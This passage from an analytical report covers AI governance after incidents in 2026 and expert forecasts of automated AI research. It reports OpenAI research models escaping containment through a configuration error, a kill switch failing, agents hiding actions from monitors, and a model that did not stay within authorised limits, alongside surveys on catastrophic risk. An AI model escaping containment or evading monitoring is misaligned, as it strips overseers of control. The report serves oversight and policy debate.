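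The second pause followed another escape. On 20 September, a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to break out of the environments that contained them. The agents succeeded in several ways, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found. It also improved its shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

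OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, but didn't announce this until 23 October. It said that by then it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a more difficult route. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a trial review earlier in the year, they had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified the repairs.

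Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that development can be stopped. No law forced OpenAI to interrupt its most valuable work, and it used the time to find and fix faults. The Hindustan Times' remark that AI companies call for a slower pace but never seem to follow through is therefore too harsh. The pauses also weaken the strongest version of the argument that competition leaves no one in charge, since a leading company stopped while its rivals could continue.

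But OpenAI stopped only after its agents had escaped, and it decided for itself when to start again. During the Flash Crash, the trading pause that ended the fall in futures prices followed a rule that people had written beforehand. OpenAI had a safety framework too, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company began rewriting it after the July attack because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's most serious risk levels. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admits in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real cyberattacks.

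The two pauses were also short, lasting 25 days in total. Anthropic estimates that the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, even if all of OpenAI's progress had stopped for those 25 days, which it did not, the longest tasks its models could complete would be only about 13% shorter than without the delay. That is enough time for engineers to repair a testing environment, but it gives society little extra time to adapt.

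In August, Anthropic said it had also halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It did so after problems with its own models, not as part of a joint pause. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic in October partly reflects training from before the pause, so it doesn't measure how much the pause slowed the company. It also isn't evidence that the industry as a whole had slowed.

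Anthropic had also weakened its formal commitment in February, when it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its new policy requires a pause only if the company has a significant lead over its competitors. If several companies followed such a policy and none was clearly ahead, none would have to pause. Anthropic's partial pause in August shows that a company may do more than its policy requires, but its rivals can't count on that.

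### Trying to slow down together

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to address this problem in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one in July, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed only to bringing in the evaluators, which it could do alone.

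Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although his company had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. The two companies that supported Amodei therefore agreed on inspection, a relatively small burden, but not on a limit to how fast anyone could develop AI.

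OpenAI followed up in November by signing agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each is studying. METR will focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning. With this access, evaluators might be able to confirm that a company had paused, which outsiders couldn't do in October. That confirmation would matter if companies were willing to stop as long as their rivals did too. ITPro describes rights to inspect and report but mentions no right to halt a training run.

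OpenAI says these agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Condon reports that days earlier Trump had told reporters the US was not going to be "putting on brakes", because he believed those calling for restraint wanted to stop America's progress while it was ahead of China.

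The California lawsuit could have more force. The state has asked for financial penalties and court orders against OpenAI. The orders could restrict how the company tests its models even if it disagreed. The case concerns only OpenAI's conduct, so an order wouldn't slow its competitors.

China and the US have started to discuss the risks directly. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents. On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would discuss how to test advanced models before release and how to keep them under human control. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether the incident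 channel was working yet.

The July attack shows how such a channel could help. OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the evidence, but they didn't discover that they were investigating the same event until they compared it, four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure. Both were American companies that already did business with each other. Without a channel, a Chinese company and an American one might take much longer to make the connection.

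Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. That would limit one use of AI but not the development of more capable models. Bessent also said that the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which may slow China but gives it no reason to slow down voluntarily. After the meeting, iDNES.cz reported, Trump said safeguards were a good thing, at least minimal ones. When a reporter asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions.

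## What researchers and forecasters expect: surveys, interviews and forecasts

AI development as a whole has never escaped human control, so researchers cannot calculate the risk from past cases and can only ask people who study it. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

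### Rating 24 risks

For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming business as usual and then assuming that governments and organisations made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance they assigned to catastrophic harm for five of the risks.

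| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | about 17% | 7% |

The list also included multi-agent risks, the failures of interacting systems that Hammond and colleagues classify. Assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave each one at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophe, and only five exceeded 10%. Multi-agent risks weren't among those five, so they fell between 5% and 10%, as did misalignment.

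Rating risks separately may not show how one leads to another, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap. In the July attack, agents cooperated in ways nobody had planned, pursued an aim their developers didn't intend, and used advanced hacking skills. An expert who foresaw such an event could have counted it under multi-agent risks, misalignment or dangerous capabilities.

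None of these figures is the probability of losing control. A software failure that cost $100 billion would count as a catastrophe even if people fixed it within a week, while a gradual loss of influence might do no comparable damage by 2030. The figures also can't be added together. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%, but it would be only 5% if all 24 were descriptions of the same event.

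The experts considered information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They thought users and the public were the most exposed to the risks, but gave most of the responsibility for reducing them to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and members rated only the risks they said they knew about, which left between 34 and 163 raters per risk. Saeri and colleagues also cite research showing that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

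### Researchers on automating their own work

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI improving itself. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were at universities. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, most often because it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Only two clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, though 16 gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive.

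Most of the researchers expected AI to assist programmers first, then handle parts of a project, and then run whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Company researchers mostly thought steady improvements would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could remove. There were exceptions, such as a professor who described AI research as an enormous search through possible settings and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A PhD student replied, in effect, that nobody can recognise a groundbreaking idea in advance, so it is hard to train a model to produce one. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues a year later fit that expectation, since their agents did the engineering well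 but showed poor research judgement.

Field and colleagues also asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and four expected a release. The paper's abstract gives a higher count for those expecting secrecy, 17 of 25, without explaining the difference. These researchers thought that a release would help competitors and use up scarce computing power. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy their investors. Both groups have been partly right, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the July attack but has continued to sell other frontier models.

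The researchers were divided over red lines, which are limits that should trigger a strong response from companies or governments. A precise limit, such as a benchmark score, might not track the danger, while a broad one, such as a ban on AI improving itself without human approval, might cover ordinary software optimisation. Almost all favoured transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research.

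The counts are rough because Field and colleagues chose some of their 182 invitees on the recommendation of others and used Claude to sort the answers for their charts. The reasons participants gave are more informative than the exact numbers on each side.

### The warning of September 2026

On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and 18 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They argue that better AI enlarges the research workforce, which then builds still better AI. They estimate that if AI could match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. Even at the current pace of efficiency gains, this artificial workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number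 of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

They expect an explosion to increase three dangers: society would have less time to adapt, people would lose oversight of the research, and a small lead in AI could become a decisive one. Having less time to adapt is most dangerous where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Rivals might also attack to stop someone from gaining a decisive lead.

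The 22 researchers report that "some tentative extrapolations" point to AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028. The result of a similar calculation, starting from METR's time horizon of at least 16 hours in May 2026, depends heavily on the doubling rate. The horizon would reach about seven months of full-time work by mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, but only about five weeks if it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier. In either case, the model would still fail half the time on tasks of that length, so someone would have to recognise the failures.

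The paper describes the evidence on computing power as mixed and reports no direct evidence on how much slow processes such as training runs would delay progress. Nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. AI might surpass people in mathematics and hacking long before it does in other fields, which would give society more time. The main text gives no probability for an explosion, but argues that the stakes justify preparing for one. The paper's proposals include a speed limit on the growth of capabilities and an option to shut down dangerous experiments.

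The list of signatories shows that the concern extends well beyond a fringe, but their agreement doesn't independently confirm the models discussed earlier. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Anton Korinek signed the paper and also co-wrote some of the studies it relies on.

### Forecasts with dates

Other forecasters have given probabilities. In August 2025, METR published a pilot study that asked AI experts and superforecasters about faster AI progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a personal forecast in his newsletter piece *Automating AI Research* (2026), where he called his belief that AI research will soon be fully automated "a reluctant view". The Forecasting Research Institute reported its panel's views on AGI in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

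| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot | August 2025 | AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters in METR's pilot | August 2025 | The same | 8% (median) |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI can build its own successor without people by the end of 2028 | about 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 | 80%; if so, median year 2050 |
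| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The year of AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 (median) |

These forecasts concern different developments, so they conflict less than they seem to. An AI system could build its own successor without tripling the pace of progress, for instance if it had to wait for computing power. The pace could also triple while people still chose every experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is especially demanding, because AI would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could take over its own development long before it met that standard in law, medicine and management.

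Differences in definition explain only part of the disagreement. Clark thinks fully automated AI research is more likely than not within three years, but many of the academics Field and colleagues interviewed expected major obstacles to it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described the fastest of these courses in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025. In it, AI begins 2027 by doing research tasks under human direction, then runs open-ended research by itself, and finally improves itself faster than people can follow. In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. OpenAI says its agents reached roughly the scenario's starting point in September 2026, a few months early. That supports the forecast of what AI could do by then, but the later steps depend on research judgement and computing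 power, where the evidence is much weaker.

### Why experts disagree

People who agree on what AI does in a laboratory can still disagree about what it means. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that some people see the use of AI in AI research as the start of Good's feedback loop. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, or to the arrival of spreadsheets, which made people more productive without taking over their work. Which comparison is better depends on how much of the work still needs people, and that share is changing.

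Where people work also affects what they believe. Company researchers see unreleased models, and one former company researcher said rapid progress had already disproved earlier objections. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies. Academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and one told Field and colleagues that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor in China said people there thought such an explosion was years away and that companies mostly wanted useful products to sell.

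Some forecasters also have money at stake. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes Sam Altman and Elon Musk as saying that the singularity, the point at which machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, has arrived. It also reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into a start-up pursuing self-improving AI. Company leaders gain from such expectations, so their announcements are weak evidence unless outsiders can check the results. But self-interest doesn't explain every warning. Pachocki and Clark call for outside audits and limits on development, which would constrain their own employers, although a warning can also advertise the power of a company's technology.

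Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. More recently, people have underestimated AI. One company researcher told Field and colleagues in 2025 that AI might need another five doublings, at four months each, before it could handle 40-hour tasks, which pointed to spring 2027. By May 2026, METR estimated that AI could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, which is at most one and a third doublings short of 40. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results. But a forecaster can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right that research judgement will take much longer to automate.

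### What expert opinion can add

A single outcome won't show which group forecasts best. If AI progress becomes three times as fast by 2029, the experts in METR's pilot will look more accurate than the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' 8% estimate could still have been right, since an event with that probability happens about one time in twelve. A fair comparison requires many forecasts with clear definitions and dates, including some that can be checked within months.

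Experts can also say in advance what would change their minds. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named several signs of an approaching acceleration:

- AI discovers a training method that works on large models, or makes pretraining much more efficient.
- A system trains a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers almost entirely by itself.
- Models become good at judging research ideas in fields they weren't trained on.
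- Companies use their most advanced systems only internally.
- People can no longer follow how a model reaches its answers.

Companies can check most of these directly, and outside evaluators could too if they had access. Insiders' opinions are most useful on questions that outsiders can't yet investigate, such as how often an AI system's idea changes a company's research plans. Company records could eventually replace those opinions.
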